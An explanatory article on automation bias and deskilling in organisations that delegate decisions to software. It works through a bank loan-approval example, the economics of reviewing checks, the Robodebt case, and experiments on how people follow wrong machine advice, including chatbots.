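# Automation bias and deskilling in organisations that delegate decisions to software

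## What automation bias and deskilling mean

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because software now does the work that kept them in practice. Researchers first studied both in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and later in hospitals, accounting firms and other offices. Both are relevant to any organisation where a person still signs off on decisions while software does a growing share of the work behind them.

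According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, though data on use within particular occupations remain scarce. When the report came out in February 2026, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

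### One loan application

In decision support, software recommends, ranks, scores or flags, and a person formally decides. For example, a bank's program checks a loan applicant's accounts and credit history, then shows a loan officer a high score and the word "approve". The officer can agree or refuse. The bank has also delegated part of the decision to the program. Delegation covers everything from software that gives advice to software that acts without approval.

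Suppose the program has counted a one-off insurance payout as regular sales. The officer notices the odd figure but approves the loan anyway because the score is high. This is automation bias, and it has led to a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from software. An omission error means missing a problem because the software did not flag it. The officer would have made one if the couple had forged a tax return and the officer had assumed nothing was wrong because the program raised no warning.

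Officers can also rely on the program too little. An officer who distrusts it and turns down a sound application that it scored correctly shows underreliance, which means rejecting or discounting correct software advice. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. Agreeing with the software does not prove automation bias. If the program judges bakeries better than the officer does, following it is usually sensible. The officer shows automation bias only if they had evidence of a mistake, or could easily have got it, and relied on the output instead of checking.

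Suppose the bank runs this way for ten years, and the officer, who used to work out by hand whether a small shop could carry its debts, can no longer do it. This is deskilling. A trainee who joined halfway through never learned how, because the software did the work that would have taught them. This is never-skilling. To find out how far either has gone, the bank would have to switch the program off and measure how many files each person gets right without it, which is their unaided performance. The bank will depend on that performance when the program breaks down or receives a case it cannot handle, because these people and their methods are its fallback.

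No single step in those ten years did much damage. Gradual risk is harm that builds up this way, through many small changes that are not disastrous on their own. Sudden risk is harm from one abrupt event or a short chain of events, such as an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

Other writers classify these skill problems differently. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, separate deskilling from never-skilling and add "mis-skilling", where the software's errors reinforce wrong habits. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use "upskilling inhibition", which is a little wider than never-skilling because it also covers advanced skills that a working doctor gets no chance to develop. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious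 Circles of Skill Erosion*, use "skill erosion" for both lost skills and skills that never formed. Separating deskilling from never-skilling is useful in practice because they have to be detected differently. A bank can detect deskilling by testing the same officer before and after the software is introduced, but a trainee who learned with the software has no earlier result, so the bank can only compare that trainee with people who learned the job another way. Both problems can also affect the same person. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out that a clinician with long general experience may still lack the mental pattern for one particular kind of case.

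### Levels of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out the ten-level scale that most later work uses. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer advises, offering a full list of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards.

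The same paper divides a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For the bakery loan, the program gathers and analyses nearly all the information and recommends an action, but the officer still releases the money.

For most purposes, a shorter scale with four levels is enough: information, advice, action with approval, and action without approval. At the first level, the program retrieves the couple's credit record and the officer interprets it. At the second, the program displays "approve". At the third, it sends the money after a single click from the officer. At the fourth, the couple have their answer before any officer has opened the file. The level set in the bank's rules may differ from the level in practice. If an officer clicks through two hundred recommendations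 before lunch, the program is making the decisions, even if the rules assign them to the officer. A time-limited veto makes the distinction even less clear, because an officer who is away from the desk has, in effect, approved.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have often used the ladder to predict performance as well as to describe how decisions are divided. They commonly hold that a higher rung improves results in routine operation but worsens them when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, answering a position paper by David Kaber, called the predictive value of such models questionable and disputed that they help anyone design or run highly automated systems. If they are right, we can use a rung to describe who holds which part of a decision, but we have to measure separately how people on that rung behave.

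### Deferring, not watching, and no longer knowing how

When the bakery fails and the bank asks why the officer let the loan through, the officer may have seen the odd payout and deferred to the score. Or the officer may never have opened the accounts because the program had been right for months. This is complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable system too little to notice when it fails. A third possibility is that the officer studied the accounts carefully but no longer knew how a one-off payout affects a forecast.

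Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make almost the same distinctions, between a reviewer who defers to the aid, an expert who has not followed the current situation, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. Their expert is not always complacent, because some jobs give a person nothing to follow until a crisis.

The differences matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Warning officers that the score can be wrong might help those who defer to it, but not those who cannot read a balance sheet. A refresher course in balance sheets would not help an officer who can read them but has stopped opening them. The bank can test for skill by giving an officer a file with a known error, hiding the score, and asking for a judgement. An officer who now catches the error already had the skill. To learn whether that officer had been deferring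 to the score or not looking at the file, the bank would need to know which pages they opened.

The three reinforce one another at work. In their study of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how reliance on software made accountants complacent, and how complacency reduced the attention that had kept them competent. Deskilling may also increase reliance, since someone who can no longer check a result has little choice but to accept it. In the medical literature, Natali and colleagues found some papers that treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others that treat it as a consequence. Experiments provide stronger evidence that automation bias exists than about whether over-reliance or deskilling comes first.

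### Two senses of deskilling

Sociologists usually use "deskilling" in a different sense, to mean dividing skilled work into simpler jobs. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers do this to lower wages and tighten control, keeping the planning for themselves and giving the execution to lower-paid workers. Part of the reasoning goes back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who saw that an employer who hires a craftsman for a whole job pays a craftsman's wage even for its simplest parts. A bank would be deskilling in Braverman's sense if it replaced ten experienced loan officers with clerks who type in figures, and kept two senior officers for the difficult cases.

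The bank's jobs now demand less skill, as management intended, but its staff need not have forgotten anything. Here we are concerned with people losing skill, which usually nobody intends and which can happen to an officer whose title, pay and formal duties stay the same. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues avoid the word "deskilling" because of this difference. Natali and colleagues treat Braverman's sense as in line with their own, which is partly justified, because people whose jobs shrink will stop practising what the old job required. But the change in the job is then a cause of the lost skill, so from here on "deskilling" means only the loss of skill.

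Losing a skill is not always harmful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of cursive writing after the keyboard and manual gear-shifting after the automatic gearbox. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that could go into learning a useful one. In their account, deskilling becomes a problem when people remain answerable for work they no longer understand and the software can still fail.

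### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument for why that trouble is hard to avoid comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that the designer of an automatic plant tends to regard the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are monitoring whether the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

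Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's behaviour, since a strange response could come from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

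People lose knowledge as well as dexterity when they don't use it often. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Former manual operators still ran the automated plants of the early 1980s. Bainbridge described those systems as "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have, a problem that was named never-skilling some decades later.

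Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace continuous monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

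Bainbridge proposes modest remedies. Operators would take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Simulators are limited because they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Frequent breakdowns help by keeping operators in practice. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training people, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

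Bainbridge cites studies for some steps of this argument but does not measure how quickly people lose skill or how much they lose. Gan and Gan cite later evidence of weaker unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but note that it does not isolate the mechanism. Some of the evidence Bainbridge cites favours automation. In one study, pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think.

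The argument also applies only partly to offices. Much of it depends on speed, and Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A loan officer whose program has crashed can wait until tomorrow or telephone a colleague. But if people learn a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows, the loan officer is worse placed to learn than the plant operator. The operator often sees the effect of an action within seconds, while a bad loan can take years to become apparent.

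## How decisions pass to software one step at a time

The bank in the earlier example would probably hand its small-business lending to a program through several small changes over some years, each justified by the results of the one before. The program might first advise staff, then set a default decision that they can override, then refer only exceptional cases to them. Later, staff might review only a sample of its decisions, and eventually they might stop reviewing them.

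### From advice to no review

At first, the program makes a recommendation and the officer reads the file. The bank saves the hours its officers used to spend collecting records and adding up figures. It still gets two assessments of every application and can investigate the cases where they differ. But even at this stage, if an officer sees the score before forming a view, nobody knows what that officer would have decided alone.

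After a year, the bank finds that officers accept 98% of recommendations. Writing out reasons for agreeing now seems like wasted effort, so the bank fills in "approve" on the form in advance and requires an explanation only from officers who change it. This saves a few minutes per file, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The bank also can no longer tell from the form whether an officer who agreed studied the accounts or never opened them.

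Once officers accept 99 in 100 of the program's recommendations, a manager asks why they still need to approve each one. Under approval by exception, the program grants ordinary applications itself and sends officers only those it marks as doubtful. If it marks one in ten, the bank saves about nine-tenths of its reviewing time. But officers no longer see the mistakes that the program fails to mark as doubtful. For example, if it counts an insurance payout as sales, it gives the bakery a high score and no officer reviews the file.

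Next the bank lets the program decide the doubtful files too, and officers examine a random sample afterwards. This is an improvement in one respect, because a random sample can include confident mistakes, so it gives a fair estimate of how often the program goes wrong. But it is poor at finding rare faults. If ten applications in 10,000 contain the same fault and officers review 200, the chance that they draw any of the ten is about 18%. Officers also find mistakes late, and a loan already paid out is harder to correct than one awaiting a signature.

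Suppose the sample turns up almost no errors for two years, and the bank drops it to save another thousand euros a year, at five euros a file. The bank then no longer measures the program's error rate, the figure that justified dropping the sample. It will eventually learn which loans went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Each of these decisions has evidence behind it, but the evidence for the later ones is weaker. The bank would see a 98% acceptance rate if the program were excellent, but also if the officers had stopped checking. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises a related result from a formal model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gürkan, in which "verification bias" can keep the people supervising a machine from learning whether its judgement is better than their own.

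The bank may still be right to take these steps, because if the program outperforms the officers, keeping them involved could make its decisions worse. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the better one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of those experiments used simpler software than today's. The experiments are therefore a weak guide to how people work with current systems.

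### When a check pays for itself

A manager deciding whether to keep a check can compare what it costs with what it prevents. It pays if:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose each check costs five euros of an officer's time, the officer catches 80% of the program's errors, and an uncaught error costs the bank 400 euros. If the program is wrong on 5% of files, each check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 = 16 euros of losses, about three times its cost. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents only 3.20 euros. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 5 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or about 1.6%, and loses the bank money below that. At a 1% error rate, checking 100,000 files would cost 500,000 euros and prevent 320,000 euros of losses.

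An improvement in the software is therefore enough to end the checking, even if everyone at the bank remains conscientious. The break-even point also depends on the share of errors officers catch. If they caught only 40%, it would double to about 3.1%. Complacency and deskilling both lower the catch rate, which makes checking look less worthwhile. A manager who responds by cutting checks removes some of the practice that kept the catch rate up.

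Vishnoi (2026) models workers who choose whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to verify the result, and shows that arbitrarily small differences in their ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. The same is true in the bank's calculation near the threshold. At an error rate of 1.6%, an officer who catches 80% of errors prevents 5.12 euros of losses per check and should check every file, while one who catches 75% prevents 4.80 euros and should check none.

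### What the sum leaves out

The formula includes only the benefit of catching an error in the file being checked. But checking also maintains the officer's skill. If the bank valued that practice at two euros a file, the break-even error rate would fall to about 0.9%. The benefit may come years later, or go to another employer if the officer leaves, so economists use separate models to study when firms will pay to preserve skill.

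The formula also treats errors in different files as independent, but software tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same circumstances recur. If the program misreads insurance payouts in 500 applications a year, the officer who catches the first error could save the bank up to 200,000 euros instead of 400. This is a good reason to check some files but a weaker reason to check all of them, because finding the same fault again adds very little. Checking a random sample provides much of the benefit if the fault is common enough to appear in it.

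The 400 euros covers only the bank's own loss, but a baker whom the program wrongly refuses may lose the shop. Counting another 600 euros of harm to people outside the bank would lower the break-even rate to about 0.6%. A court can force a company to count such harm by making it liable. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to share that liability between the manufacturer, who decides how accurate to make an AI system, and the user, who relies on its prediction.

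This calculation omits the fact that reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions, which favours less checking. If an officer reverses one good decision in a hundred, and each of those mistakes also costs the bank 400 euros, each check costs about four euros more and the break-even rate rises to roughly 2.8%.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

All these calculations assume that the officer cares about the bank's losses as much as the bank does, but the officer makes the effort and the bank bears most of the loss. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, analysed the cost of aligning the two sides' interests in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). They found that keeping people vigilant gets more expensive as the AI gets more reliable.

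The bank cannot observe attention, so suppose it pays a bonus for every file that turns out to be right. An officer who accepts all the program's decisions without checking them still collects the bonus whenever the program is right. Attention changes the outcome only on files where the program is wrong, so as those become rarer, the bonus has to grow to make the effort worthwhile. With the earlier figures, it must be at least 5 ÷ (error rate × 0.8) euros.

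| Program's error rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Bonus needed per correct file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €32.00 | €62.50 |
| 1% | €3.20 | €625 |
| 0.1% | €0.32 | €6,250 |

At an error rate of 10%, a check takes five euros of effort and prevents 32 euros of losses. But to get the check done this way, the bank would have to pay 62.50 euros on nearly every file, and an officer who did nothing would still collect the money on nine files in ten. The bank may therefore abandon a check that would have benefited it.

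Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, including spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers, the necessary payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but it may grow far more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum they prove for these schemes rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum for proportional pay by ten and the minimum for the other schemes by only one and a half.

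Much of the model's result depends on its assumption that payments cannot fall below zero. A bank that could fine an officer 625 euros for every bad file would not need to pay a 625-euro bonus for every good one. But few people would take a job with such fines, and at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would have to be ten times as large. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. A loan officer who takes professional pride in the work, or fears being the one who approved a fraud, may keep checking for less money. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model cannot show how much these norms help because it leaves them out.

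According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm in this position may rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI entirely is the last step of the bank's sequence, and here the firm takes it because keeping people vigilant costs too much. Oversight costs less if the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, since people know where to look.

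Yin and colleagues suggest instead planting errors on purpose and paying a bonus for correcting them. If the bank planted errors in 5% of files, a bonus of 125 euros for each one caught would compensate the officer for the effort of checking. The bonuses would average five euros per file, however accurate the program became. But the bank might not find the checks worth paying for. At an error rate of 1%, it would pay five euros per file to prevent 3.20 euros of losses, so the scheme would be worthwhile only if the bank also counted some of what the simple sum omits.

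*Use It or Slowly Lose It* (2026), by James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, places the greatest difficulty at a different point, where AI output is usually but not always right. Workers in its model choose whether to make the effort of verifying the output, and do not bear the full cost of errors they let through. In the school's podcast episode *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Shumsky explains that people keep checking an AI that is predictably bad, and that no harm results if they stop checking a perfect one. Between these extremes, passing the output on is easier than checking it. A better AI can then reduce the firm's profits, because workers become more tempted to disengage and the firm has to spend more on incentives. Taylor doubts that progress will take firms out of this range, since they apply each improved system to harder problems.

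The two models seem to disagree about highly reliable AI. Bastani and Cachon find that vigilance is most expensive there, while Siderius and colleagues find little to worry about. The findings are compatible if the price of vigilance keeps rising while its value to the firm falls, until the firm stops paying for it. Singh and colleagues report that the most profitable level of pay in the Siderius model does not move in only one direction as AI quality improves. Whether it is harmless to stop paying for vigilance depends on the remaining errors, especially how many cases share them and who bears the consequences.

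### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong on both counts, using software much simpler than AI. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, had for years compared the earnings people reported with their tax records. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, because benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight and the tax records often gave only a yearly total. Compliance officers therefore chose about 20,000 of the more serious-looking mismatches to investigate each year. They contacted the recipient and, where necessary, obtained payslips from the employer before working out whether there was a debt.

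In July 2015 officers at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, stopped routinely seeking the employer's records. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they could not, the department spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings. During 2016 it moved the work to an online system that could send the letter, do the averaging and raise the debt without an officer looking at the file. By the end of the year the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

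A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a tax year, then claim benefits in the second half and truthfully report no earnings. The software would spread the wages over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so the student would appear to have concealed A$500 a fortnight for six months. The software divided correctly, but the rule was wrong, so the error recurred wherever someone's earnings had been uneven, which is common among people who move on and off benefits. These people also bore the cost, because a false debt that someone paid looked like recovered money in the government's accounts.

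The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging income, yet in 2015 Cabinet received a proposal indicating that no change in the law was needed. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against averaged debts. The department did not appeal, but it kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a test case was before the Federal Court. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

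In Robodebt, officials deliberately removed the officers' checks within about eighteen months to save money, despite warnings, so it is a poor example of drift that nobody noticed. It is better evidence of how useful those checks had been. An officer with the student's payslips would have seen that there was no debt. Without the officers, recipients had to do the checking themselves, and many no longer had the papers.

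### Delegated work in 2026

Software companies have gone furthest in delegating their own work. Google (2026) reported in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the share in 2024 as 25%. This is action with approval on the four-level scale. Engineers had also begun to supervise teams of agents instead of prompting for each piece of code. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year job in three months. If the same number of engineers had to review all the resulting code, they would have an eighth of the time for each part. The 75% figure does not show whether engineers read every line before approving the code.

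At OpenAI, researchers hand whole tasks to agents. Over the six months before the company's September report, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). Several of its teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. This saved the teams time, but they presumably no longer saw as regularly what their colleagues found difficult.

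Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as a new bottleneck in science. It calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and says peer review will need new approaches to keep functioning. Such a bottleneck means scientists have more ideas than they can test, which is different from accepting ideas without testing them.

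Most workplaces have not gone this far. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. They find that the shift from doing work to checking it appears in experiments, but so far barely appears in labour-market data.

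## Why people follow wrong advice from a machine

A person who reviews a program's decisions prevents losses only if they notice its mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people notice them in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid.

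### The flight experiment

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each used a simple flight simulator. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Over eight runs of about eight minutes each, there were 100 such events.

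Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could have caught every failure by checking them.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. The other group has no commission rate because it received no instructions.

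Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people still relied on it as much.

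The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. According to Aviation Today, Skitka's explanations are that people avoid mental effort, work less hard when they share a job, and treat the computer as an authority, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these.

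In a second experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Some students worked in pairs, some were ordered to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of this reliably reduced either kind of error. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It had no effect on omission errors, which makes sense because people have no instruction to prompt a check when the software misses something.

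### Where the attention goes

The standard explanation comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but they argue that both depend on attention. In the bank example, the officer would come to trust the program after months of good advice, and would spend less time on the accounts and more on customers. Because the program is usually right, the officer would see nothing go wrong and conclude that skipping the accounts is safe, and the habit would grow stronger each week.

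If a program fails to flag a forged tax return, the tax officer misses the forgery because they are no longer looking for one. If a program recommends a bad loan, the loan officer may approve it despite contrary evidence on the screen. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes three ways this can happen. Some people do not check all the relevant information, some see the contradictory information but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in.

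Someone who notices a failure usually trusts the software less and checks it more for a while. Manzey and colleagues found that an automated aid's failures affected people's behaviour more than its successes did. But someone who misses a failure learns nothing from it, and may take the lack of a visible problem as further evidence that the software works.

Expertise does not prevent people from following a machine's wrong advice. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not remove it. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which pilots received a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

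Pilots' explanations are of limited help in finding out why they follow wrong advice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots who explained their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If loan officers do the same, even honest ones will give their bank unreliable answers about whether they checked the accounts.

One weakness of the attention account is that it rests largely on experiments where people had several things to do at once. Parasuraman and Manzey say that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. But *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier research that found automation bias in people with only one task. Mental load mattered more, especially how hard it was to verify the output. An officer with plenty of time and only one file may still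 defer to the score if checking it means rebuilding a cash-flow forecast.

People can also rely too little on a machine. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the problem that people who have to detect a signal tend to disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice would help them.

### Why people miss rare errors

As software improves, people tend to catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. One reason is that they check its output less often. Another is that when they do check, they need stronger evidence to conclude that the software is wrong, which is partly reasonable.

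Suppose an odd figure appears in 80% of the files that the bank's program gets wrong and in 10% of those it gets right. If the program errs on one file in ten, a file with an odd figure has a 47% chance of being one of its mistakes. If it errs on one file in a hundred, that chance is only about 7%, and an officer who overruled the program whenever a file contained an odd figure would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

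So the officer is right not to overrule the program on that evidence alone, but should still open the accounts. With the earlier figures, a 7% chance of losing 400 euros is an expected loss of about 30 euros, and a check costs five, so it is a mistake to skip the check because the case is probably fine.

Fewer errors can get through even when officers catch a smaller share of them. If the program is wrong on 10% of files and officers miss 20% of its errors, 20 errors get through per 1,000 files. If the program's error rate falls to 1% and officers then miss 80% of its errors, eight get through, and the bank has fewer bad loans. The risk is greater if the program suddenly gets worse, for instance after a change in tax forms, because officers will go on checking as though it were still right 99% of the time.

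### More automation, worse recoveries

How much of a task the software does also matters. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the automation chose the action rather than only analysing information.

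For the bank, that boundary lies between a program that shows how much debt a bakery can carry and one that displays "approve". The officer has to give the bakery some thought to turn the first program's analysis into a decision, but only has to accept the second program's recommendation.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute this pattern's predictive value for highly automated systems, and the 18 experiments do not settle the dispute. The experiments also compare levels of automation in general, so poor performance after a failure need not come from automation bias. In their own experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual control only with the most highly automated aid, but showed complacency and automation bias at every level tested. Keeping software to an advisory role may therefore make it easier for people to take over without making them better at spotting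 bad advice.

### How to measure reliance

Researchers need to know whether people follow advice because it is right or merely because the machine gave it. The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that people follow. A second measure is the share of right advice that they follow, which is low if they rely on the machine too little (underreliance).

These two measures are flawed because someone who gives the same wrong answer as the machine may have reached it independently. In many experiments, people therefore answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. The researchers can then count how many correct answers people changed to wrong ones after wrong advice, and how many wrong answers they corrected after right advice.

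Suppose two loan officers, Anna and Ben, each decide the same 100 files. A program recommends the right decision on 90 of them and the wrong one on ten. Both officers record a decision before seeing the program's recommendation, and both end up agreeing with it on 90 files.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the program | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right advice followed | 88 of 90 (98%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
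| Wrong advice followed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Right first answers changed to wrong after wrong advice | 0 of 8 (0%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 82 |

Ben follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so his agreement doesn't indicate whether the program is correct. Anna followed wrong advice twice, but she had made both mistakes before she saw the advice, so neither is evidence of automation bias. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think Anna and Ben equally careful.

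The program helps Ben, who gets 82 files right with it and would have got 76 right alone. But the program would have got 90 right without him. An experiment can show both whether the program helps Ben and whether the bank benefits from having him involved only if it also records how people and software each do alone.

The drawback of asking for a first answer is that it makes people think about the file before they see the advice. Ben might do even worse in a normal week, when the score is the first thing on his screen. Experiments that don't ask for a first answer avoid this problem, but they have to compare people who received advice with similar people who did not.

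### What language models add

The aid in the flight experiment could only announce an event and name a button. A language model can also give reasons for its advice, in confident, fluent prose, whether or not the advice is right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people use such a model on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

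In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

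In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation.

The 80% figure makes the effect look larger than it is. Most people working alone also got these puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they would have been tempted to give. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, then in about 27 of every 100 consultations where it gave a wrong answer, someone got a puzzle wrong that they would otherwise have got right. In many of the others, people would have been wrong anyway.

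The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, five percentage points more than those without it. But their confidence in their answers rose by almost twelve points, from 65% to 77%, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

In one further experiment, people had only 30 seconds per puzzle and did worse whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In another, Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment does not show which of them worked.

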